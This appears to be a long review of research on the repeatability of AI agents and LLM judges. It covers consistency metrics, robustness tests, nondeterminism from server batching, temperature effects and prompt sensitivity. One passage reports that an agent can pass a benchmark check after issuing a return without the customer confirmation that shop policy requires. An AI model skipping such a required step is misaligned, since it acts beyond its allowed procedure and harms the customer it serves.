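The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and reaches its maximum when they have no actions in common. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, if a refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, asks the customer to confirm and pays the refund, but swaps the first two steps in a second run, the action frequencies are identical and the frequency score is 1. The edit distance is two replacements out of four actions, so the order score is 0.5. For resources, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a score of e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

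Rabanser and colleagues average the three parts of consistency, then average the result with robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order, and their use of resources varied widely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can vary more. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has since adopted several of the measures, with minimum results set before the runs.

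The slow progress is hard to judge, partly because the study used only 26 airline tasks. With so few, the choice of tasks alone can give an average success rate a standard error of up to almost 10 percentage points. The temperature settings may also have favored older models, since five of the six models listed as reasoning models came out in 2025 or 2026 and ran with their default randomness. This effect may be small, though, because temperature zero did not make coding agents' scores steadier in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues.

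### What the outcome score measures

The outcome score is a rescaled disagreement rate. Two runs on a task disagree about success with probability D = 2p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so

outcome score = 1 − 2D

In practice, evaluators have to estimate p from a few runs, which makes the score too high on average. The observed success rate over K runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, and this adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, as if by tossing a coin, should score zero but gets 0.2 on average with five runs:

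| True success rate on a task | True score | Average score with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

All the models had five runs, so the error does not favor any of them. But it compresses the scale, because the average score equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. A real improvement of 0.10 in outcome consistency appears as 0.08, which makes progress look a fifth slower than it was. Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating the score as 1 − 2D, where D is the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

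Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study with 14 models. After correction for the five runs, this range would mean that 16% to 44% of pairs of runs disagreed. These figures are only a rough guide because, according to the final paper, readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the outcome calculation.

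The score also counts repeated failure as consistency, so an agent that fails every task in every run scores a perfect 1. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. GPT-4o's low disagreement rate on the hardest GAIA questions in the web-research study has the same explanation. A high outcome score therefore indicates reliable success only if pass^k is also high.

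### Reworded requests and failing tools

To measure robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users type. They divided the average success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the originals and capped the result at 1. Some models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA but little on τ-bench, where the agent has fewer possible actions.

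A ratio of averages can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent solves only the first 50 of 100 tasks in the original wording and only the other 50 after rewording. The ratio is 1, a perfect score, although every result has flipped. Research on prompt sensitivity often compares results task by task, which would reveal these flips.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed, but the test may have been easier than it sounds. A program made 20% of tool calls fail, with errors such as timeouts. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have seen an error in only about 2% of its calls.

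*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, rewording and tool failures in one experiment. The result is a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which gives the probability of succeeding in all k runs when the rewording has strength ε and the tools fail at a rate set by λ. The main experiment used 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. Gupta ran each task twice under every combination of three levels of rewording, two levels of tool failure, two models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and two agent designs. Another 320 runs tested individual types of failure, bringing the total to 1,280.

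Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording, or from five failures in 160 runs to 19. The other comparisons involve much smaller differences. Gupta concludes that ReAct, a simple design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, is more robust than Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Under the strongest rewording, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% of runs and Reflexion in 86.3%, a difference of three runs out of 80. Gupta also finds that rate limits, which temporarily block an agent that calls a tool too often, do the most damage. They led to five failures in 80 runs, compared with one for timeouts, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

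Gupta also writes that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap in the published results by domain is smaller. That gap was on travel and online shopping tasks, where agents succeeded in 87.5% of runs and in both runs on 75% of tasks. The experiment ran each combination only twice, so it could not show how pass^k falls beyond k = 2.

The main experiment is close to a gauge study, because every model and agent design attempted every task at every level of rewording and tool failure. Gupta reports only averages, but the same data could show how much of the variance comes from tasks, wording, tool failures and repeated runs, and whether particular tasks are sensitive to particular wordings.

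### Computer-use agents and paired tests

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied how to make agents more consistent when they operate a computer by clicking and typing. On the benchmark OSWorld, an agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time and compared results on the same tasks, with three runs of each. They counted a task as reliable if all three runs succeeded. They used McNemar's test, without the −1 in the earlier formula, to compare the number of tasks that became reliable (b) with the number that stopped being reliable (c).

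A second test, the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, uses the change in the number of successful runs on each task. It ranks these changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. It can therefore detect an improvement from one success to two, which McNemar's test ignores here.

| Change | Agent's model | Tasks solved in all three runs, before and after | Net tasks gained, b − c |
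|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen3-VL | 22.2% → 16.6% | −20 |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% → 18.0% | +20 |
| | UI-TARS | 15.2% → 20.5% | +19 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | GPT-5 | 45.4% → 41.6% | −10 (not significant) |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% → 35.5% | −1 (not significant) |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22 |
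| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 (not significant) |
| Retries with specific feedback | GPT-5 | 45.4% → 63.2% | +68 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% → 70.6% | +34 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% → 63.4% | +100 |

The researchers removed the randomness from the model by setting the temperature to zero and using software that prevents other requests on the same server from affecting the calculation. This helped two agents and hurt the third, and a lot of variation remained. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of runs but in all three runs on only 16.6% of tasks. The remaining variation presumably came from outside the model, for example from how quickly a window opened. Giving Qwen the same written plan in every run brought it back to about where it started, at 21.9%.

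GPT-5's net loss of 10 reliable tasks under cosmetic changes understates how many tasks changed status. Because the loss was not significant under McNemar's test, at least 28 tasks must have changed status. At least 19 stopped being reliable, and at least nine became reliable. Some of these tasks would probably have changed status even in an unchanged environment, because three new runs of an inconsistent agent often give a different result.

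Clearer instructions helped all three agents at least a little. This fits the results of Borkakoty and colleagues, whose agents often disagreed on return requests that depended on ambiguous clauses. But the researchers used the benchmark's scoring program to rewrite the instructions, so the agents learned more about what the program would check than a user could normally tell them. The feedback had a similar advantage because it came from a language model that knew how the attempt had scored. The model told the agent what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. When Kimi could retry but was told only that it had failed, it reached 49.6%, compared with 63.4% when it also got explanations. A shop could use even this simpler method only for tasks where it can detect failure automatically and undo what the agent did.

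Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers also extracted plans from earlier runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the feedback missed changes Claude had made by writing code instead of clicking.

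### Whether reliability follows from capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can investigate them and add safeguards, which is much harder when it fails on different tasks each time.

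An agent with average success m cannot have a true outcome score below (2m − 1)². At 90% success the score can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1, and the two agents in the earlier table are at these extremes. At 99% success it is at least 0.96. The measure is therefore not independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe it that way, but accuracy largely determines it only when success or failure is nearly certain. Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are good evidence for their reply, since the two models differed by nine points in average success and by 30 points in pass^20.

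How much the remaining failures matter depends on the use. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they doubt that agents will reach full reliability in three years, as a straight-line extension of the current trend would predict. They consider lower reliability acceptable for an assistant whose work a person checks, and some variation is useful for brainstorming.

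### Different failures and missing answer keys

Like the pass/fail marks in the web-research study, measures based on success count two different wrong decisions as agreement. If a customer is owed $40 and an agent pays nothing in one run and $400 in the next, both runs fail and the outcome score is still 1. Successful runs can also differ in ways that matter. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass their check after issuing a return without getting the customer's confirmation, a step the shop's policy requires.

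Some benchmarks record each decision as well as its grade. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents review medical records, separates cases where all runs reach the same correct verdict (pass^k) from those where all runs reach the same wrong one. A case counts as disagreement if its runs reach different wrong verdicts.

Measuring success also requires an answer key, which many real decisions lack. Yao and colleagues rewrote their tasks until each had only one permitted outcome, and ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for mistakes. This made grading objective, but it also removed the ambiguous requests on which agents are most likely to disagree. Even careful keys can be wrong, as the 24 faulty airline tasks show. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, accuracy rose but consistency did not reliably improve. This would be expected if the keys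 were wrong, because a wrong key turns five successes into five failures and leaves the outcome consistency score at 1.

Comparing decisions directly, as the triage gauge studies do, requires no answer key. Customer-service benchmarks already save the final state of the database after each run. Evaluators could compare these states between runs to measure how often the agent's actions differ, including on ambiguous requests with no single correct answer.

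## Identical requests replayed to hosted models

In customer-service benchmarks, some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer. A stricter test of repeatability is to send a model the same request, character for character, and compare the replies. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, did this with *hosted* models, which run on a provider's servers and answer many users at once.

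The researchers originally planned to study whether a judge model could predict from an unfinished solution whether the final answer would be right. Before collecting data, they set a written standard for how stable the judge had to be. The judge failed both main tests, so they never reached their original question and published an analysis of the failure instead.

### Two failed stability tests

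In the first test, GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each arithmetic problem. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, was given part of each solution and estimated the probability that its answer would be right. The four solutions were ranked by these probabilities. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session and compared the original and repeated rankings using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

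In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests again and counted how many rankings came back exactly the same. The judge ran at temperature zero in both tests.

| | Repeat in the same session | Replay on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions in each ranking | 4 | 10 |
| Measure | Median rank correlation | Identical rankings |
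| Required | 0.90 | 99 of 100 |
| Result | 0.40 | 78 of 100 |

The first requirement, a median correlation of 0.90, meant that at least half of the rankings had to repeat exactly, because with four solutions and no ties, swapping two adjacent solutions lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

Every request in the two tests received a valid reply, and the provider reported the same model name throughout. Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts in all, but that number includes calibration, abandoned sessions and failed connections. The two verdicts are based on 31 groups of rankings and 100 replays.

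### A preference for one label

An earlier version of the first test had failed even more badly. The judge had to answer "A" or "B", with one letter meaning the solution was right and the other that it was wrong. When Zhu and Zhang swapped the letters' meanings, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63.

To measure the bias, they asked each question twice, once with each meaning, and converted the judge's probability p of a right answer into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). If z₁ and z₂ are the results under the two meanings, then

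score = (z₁ + z₂) / 2

bias = (z₁ − z₂) / 2

A judge that responds only to the solution gives the same log-odds both times, so its bias is zero. The median bias here was 0.25, enough to move a probability of 50% to 56%. In 5% of cases it was at least 1.39 in either direction, enough to move 50% to 80% or 20%. The bias also differed between right and wrong solutions, so it could change their ranking as well as shift every score by the same amount.

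Averaging the two answers cancels most of this bias, much as showing a judge two chatbot answers in both orders cancels a preference for the first. The test that ended at 0.40 already used the average, so something else must have caused it to fail.

### Gaps far below the noise floor

The judge's probabilities were very steady. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a measurement, the probability typically moved by 0.0067 (the judge's noise floor), well within the 0.03 they had allowed.

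The median gap between the two most similar solutions in a group was about 0.0000000003, roughly 20 million times smaller than the noise floor. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions were exactly tied. Tiny changes in the probabilities were therefore enough to reorder the solutions.

Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task produced these near-ties. GPT-4o-mini solved 78% of the problems correctly, and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions. In the rest, the judge had to rank four solutions that were all right or all wrong. Its rankings were most repeatable when it saw half of each solution, with a median correlation of 0.77. The median was zero when it saw a quarter of each, probably because the solutions had barely diverged. It was also zero when the judge saw the full solutions, because the probabilities of equally correct solutions had converged. A judge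 might not fail this badly when comparing answers of clearly different quality.

The same problem arises in a gauge study if all the parts are nearly identical. Chemists deal with it by stating a *detection limit*, the smallest amount of a substance that an instrument can reliably distinguish from none. Zhu and Zhang recommend something similar for rankings. A researcher would measure the noise floor and the gaps in a pilot, then exclude pairs too close to separate, using a rule fixed before the main test.

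They also tried to find the judge's detection limit with errors of known size. They built sets of one correct solution and nine flawed ones, and the judge ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 88% of 3,060 comparisons. Even when the error changed the answer by less than 0.1%, the judge ranked the correct solution higher 76% of the time. But for four of the five types of error, larger errors were no easier to detect. In a small group of off-by-one errors that at least doubled the answer or changed it by a similar amount, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time, worse than guessing. A single detection limit based on error size would therefore be misleading.

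More sampling would not have rescued the first test. Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that gives a simple right-or-wrong verdict many times, with the share of "right" verdicts serving as its probability:

| Verdicts per measurement | Calls to the judge | Median rank correlation | Simulated tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 0.33 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 0.40 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 0.57 | 0 of 500 |

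The standard error of such a share is √(p(1 − p)/M) for M verdicts. Since the study limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, shrinking the standard error to the size of the median gap would take at least 10¹⁵ verdicts per solution. No number of verdicts would be enough for exact ties.

### How server load changes the arithmetic

The judge's output most likely changed because of rounding that varies with the way servers process several requests together, since temperature zero rules out random sampling. Such small changes could reorder solutions that were nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains the rounding in detail.

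Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

On a shared server, the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is:

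1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch affects how the server's *kernels*, the small programs that do the calculations, divide up long sums. With a small batch, for example, a kernel may split one sum between several processor cores to keep them all busy.
3. A different split means a different order of additions, and therefore slightly different rounding.
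4. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the next token, which can tip a near-tie.
5. The model continues from the new token, so the rest of the reply can change too.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results, although many people had blamed varying outputs on processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a customer controls only one request in the batch and cannot see the others.

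The lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would have differed at least 92% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Such a difference in wording would rarely change a decision, so comparing the exact text of replies greatly overstates how often decisions differ.

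### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

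The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, adopted the approach soon afterwards, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The approach mainly helps people who run their own models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, hosted services don't guarantee identical output, and Anthropic's documentation warns that results can vary at temperature zero.

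Besides batch size, the number and type of graphics processors affect rounding, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that they change a model's replies. The effect is especially large in models that reason at length, because a small difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Zhu and Zhang tested the remedy with a judge on their own server, using the batch-invariant mode of a program called vLLM. They sent the same 100 ranking requests repeatedly, first with no other traffic and then alongside eight streams of other requests:

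| | Quiet server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rankings, valid replies only | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| Identical rankings, with invalid replies counted as mismatches | 92.8% | 83.0% |

Zhu and Zhang emphasize that disagreement rose by a factor of 8.4 under load, from 1.28% to 10.75%. This figure leaves out replies in which the judge's list was not a valid ranking, although Zhu and Zhang's preset rule was to count such replies as mismatches. By that rule, disagreement rose from 7.2% to 17%, a factor of about 2.4.

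Either way, the busy server's rankings were much less repeatable, which should not happen if the kernels are fully batch-invariant. Zhu and Zhang don't know why this happened, and they tested only one model, one type of processor and one level of traffic. They advise measuring repeatability under realistic load instead of relying on a software setting. The result also shows that load alone can cause as much variation as they saw in hosted models, but not that load caused the variation in those models.

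### Other days and other providers

The second test compared rankings a day apart, so the provider might have changed the model overnight. Zhu and Zhang checked by sending the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median match between two rounds was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days. The original 78% was within the range for rounds on the same day, so the delay probably made no difference.

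A repeat over five more days gave almost the same result, with 81.5% on the same day and 81.0% across days. The rate within a single day ranged from 78% to 82.5%. Nothing the researchers could observe in advance identified the worst day, so waiting for a better time to run a test is not practical.

Switching providers did not help much either. Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests to models from four companies, again five times a day on two days. The median same-day match was 88% for DeepSeek, 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 78% for Qwen and 74% for Mistral, or disagreement rates of 12% to 26%. Since the models also differ, the figures do not show which company runs its servers more consistently.

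Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code that is supposed to identify the version of the system that produced it. It did not predict whether two rankings would match:

- Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprint.
- OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day. Rankings with the same fingerprint matched 85% of the time and those with different fingerprints 88%.
- DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but 12% of its rankings still did.

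A fixed model name or fingerprint can help a researcher notice an update, but it does not guarantee the same answer.

### Three measures of the same 100 replays

How bad the 78% result looks depends on what counts as a match. Zhu and Zhang scored the same 100 replays in three ways:

| What has to match | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full ranking of ten solutions | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| The top choice | 95 of 100 | 95% |
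| The order of each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 | 98.6% |

A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, so 100 rankings contain 4,500. Only 64 pairs changed order, but they were spread over 22 rankings, and one changed pair is enough to make a ranking count as different. In 11 of those 22, the only change was that two adjacent solutions swapped places. The other 11 contained the remaining 53 changed pairs, about five each.

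Chance explains part of the difference between the three rates. Random rankings would agree on half of all pairs and a tenth of the top choices, but almost never on the full order. After correcting for chance, as agreement coefficients do, the rates are about 97% for pairs, 94% for top choices and 78% for full rankings, so most of the difference remains.

Zhu and Zhang conclude that the measure of repeatability should match the decision that depends on it. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of ten answers needs only the top choice to repeat. Someone who trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers needs the pairs to repeat. Exact agreement is appropriate if the full ranking will be used, for example in a published league table. Using a stricter measure than the decision requires means rejecting usable judges, and using one that is too lenient means making claims that the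 data do not justify.

Researchers also have to make the choice before they see the results. Someone who saw the data first could have reported 98.6% and called the judge almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the full ranking in advance, so they reported a failure. But their original study would have needed only the order of right and wrong solutions, so the full ranking may have been too strict even by their own rule.

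### Who passes a "99 of 100" test

A threshold can also be unsuitable because chance affects the result of any test. The *operating characteristic* of a test is the probability of passing it at each level of true quality. Factories use it in acceptance sampling, where an inspector checks a few parts to decide whether to accept the whole delivery.

If a judge's rankings truly match with probability p, and the requests are independent, the probability of at least 99 matches in 100 is

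p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance of no mismatches and the second is the chance of exactly one. For p = 0.99, they are 0.366 and 0.370, so a judge that exactly meets the 99% standard would pass only about 74% of the time. The next table compares this test with two more lenient ones:

| True match rate | At least 99 of 100 | At least 98 of 100 | At least 196 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
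| 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| 98% | 40% | 68% | 63% |
| 95% | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Allowing a second mismatch makes the test fairer to a 99% judge, but it also passes a 95% judge more often. Testing 200 requests and allowing four mismatches makes the test less likely to fail a 99% judge and less likely to pass a 95% one. Requests are often related, however, and the 100 in this study came from only 25 arithmetic problems. Mismatches may then occur together, making the outcome depend more on luck than the table suggests.

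The best of the four hosted models matched 87.9% of the time and would have passed the original test about once in 27,000 attempts. Zhu and Zhang had therefore set a threshold that none of these models could realistically meet. They could have learned this beforehand, and they now recommend a fixed order of work:

1. *Pilot.* Send a small set of requests repeatedly, and measure the noise floor and the gaps between the things to be compared.
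2. *Simulate.* Calculate how often a healthy judge and a degraded one would pass the proposed test. Zhu and Zhang suggest at least 90% for the healthy judge and at most 10% for the degraded one.
3. *Fix the threshold.* Do this only if the test can tell the two apart, and do not change it once the main study has begun.

They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the number they made, would have shown that neither threshold could be reached. What counts as a healthy judge depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict, not on the order of work.

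A researcher who needs a stable full ranking can combine several rankings. In a *Borda count*, each solution gets points for its position in every ranking, and the totals set the final order. Zhu and Zhang simulated this using the variation they had measured within a day. Two final orders matched 94% of the time when each combined three rankings, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. They treat these figures as a guide for planning, not as evidence that the method works. The simulation modeled the variation as swaps between neighboring solutions, which may be too optimistic for near-ties. If the judge puts two solutions in either order equally often, their final order stays random however many rankings the researcher combines.

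They also limit their claims about other judges. The analysis of label bias and near-ties covers one judge, one kind of arithmetic problem, one prompt template and one language. The tests with other providers extend only the findings on replays.

### Temperature settings in automated grading

Zhu and Zhang set the temperature to zero throughout. Several studies from 2026 measured how much that setting improves the repeatability of automated grading. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) had open-weight judges compare pairs of chatbot answers or score each answer separately, ten times at each of six temperatures. Yagubyan also repeated the flip-rate experiment at temperature zero. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures.

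| Judge and task | Measure of variation | Zero or near zero | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing between two answers | Flip rate | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, choosing between two answers | Flip rate | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-Next, choosing between two answers | Disagreement rate | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next, scoring each answer separately | Disagreement rate | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning first, then scoring | Disagreement rate | 9% | 18% |
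| Judge in the sycophancy study | Standard deviation of scores | 0.07 | 1.01 |

Lower temperatures made every judge in the table more repeatable, but by widely varying amounts. The two flip rates at temperature zero are slightly too low for a fair comparison, because Yagubyan ran only ten trials there rather than 50. With few trials, chance makes the most common verdict look more dominant than it is. A question that truly splits evenly would have an average flip rate of 38% in ten trials and 44% in 50. But some of the remaining flips may come from the random order of the two answers, which temperature does not control.

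The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times at each setting. At temperature zero, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell clearly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's scores for completeness became slightly more variable.

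More repeatable judges were not more accurate. In the study by Li, Sleem and colleagues, the two main judges' agreement with human labels changed by at most two percentage points between temperatures of 0.01 and 1. In the sycophancy study, the judge's average scores followed the intended order of the replies equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. At temperature 1, a single score was unreliable, but an average of five was still useful.

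Setting the temperature to zero can even hide uncertainty. *GYROval* cites a warning from Evan Miller, author of a guide to error bars for AI evaluations, that this may only move variance from runs to questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions in a true/false test. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions it had more than a 50% chance of passing and always fails the rest. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

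A score based on one run per question is therefore no more precise than before. Repeating the runs would improve its precision at temperature 1 but not at temperature zero. The score can also change. If high chances of success are more common than low ones, with density proportional to the chance p, the average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature zero.

For many newer models the setting is not available at all. Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of zero, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), and Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, encountered the same restriction with GPT-5 when they built an automatic grader for a machine-learning course. They graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of four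 models:

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest difference for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 6.5 points |

Hajizada and colleagues attribute the pattern to temperature, because GPT-4.1 accepts a temperature of zero while the GPT-5 models they used require at least 1. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of temperature. Requiring identical totals is strict, like requiring identical full rankings, because a changed mark on any question usually changes the total. It would suit a course that publishes exact marks, but if students receive only letter grades, the share of students whose grade changes would be more relevant.

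Evaluators may also use a high temperature without realizing it. Tamba found that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute never set a temperature for its pass/fail judge, so the provider applied its default of 1. On borderline items, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. With the temperature at zero, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when Tamba restricted the model to the most likely token at each step. Tamba recommends that such tools report, alongside the safety scores, how often the judge's verdict changes between identical runs.

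## Changing the prompt or the model

Replaying identical requests measures repeatability under a single configuration. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions or moves the agent to another model also needs to know how many decisions will change. Most research on *prompt sensitivity* summarizes the effect of wording with the *spread*, which is the score under the best prompt minus the score under the worst.

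### The spread between prompts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median spread in accuracy of 7.5 percentage points. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, and 88 points for the larger LLaMA-2-70B in a wider search of 320 formats. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so a comparison using a single format could favor either model.

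Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are still sensitive to changes in their input. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, on average, under the most damaging change of each kind:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
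|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled stray quotation marks and line breaks much better than the small Llama model did, but typos and missing words still hurt them. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also attributed more than 25% of the variance in right/wrong marks to the changes to the questions for the commercial models, and about half for most of the open-weight ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include run-to-run variation and are upper limits for the effect of the changes.

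The same problem affects labeling tasks. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a recent Gemini model labeled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under each of three rewordings of its instructions, the model reproduced 84% to 89% of its original labels. Some of the remaining 11% to 16% may be ordinary run-to-run variation. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, measured such variation by rerunning its original prompts before judging the effect of paraphrases.

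### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators mark answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways. The older method used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, it ignored the model's written reply and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The newer method used an LLM judge to read the reply.

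Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is probably a misprint for 1.7, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.3. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program good enough to recognize equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

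The scoring method still affects newer models' results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that, on cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answer options but 45.7% when the model wrote out its answer. The same change raised Qwen3.6's score from 59.2% to 85.9%. In another test, the scoring program read only the last line of each reply. Switching between three prompt styles changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7, partly because the style affected whether the answer appeared on that line.

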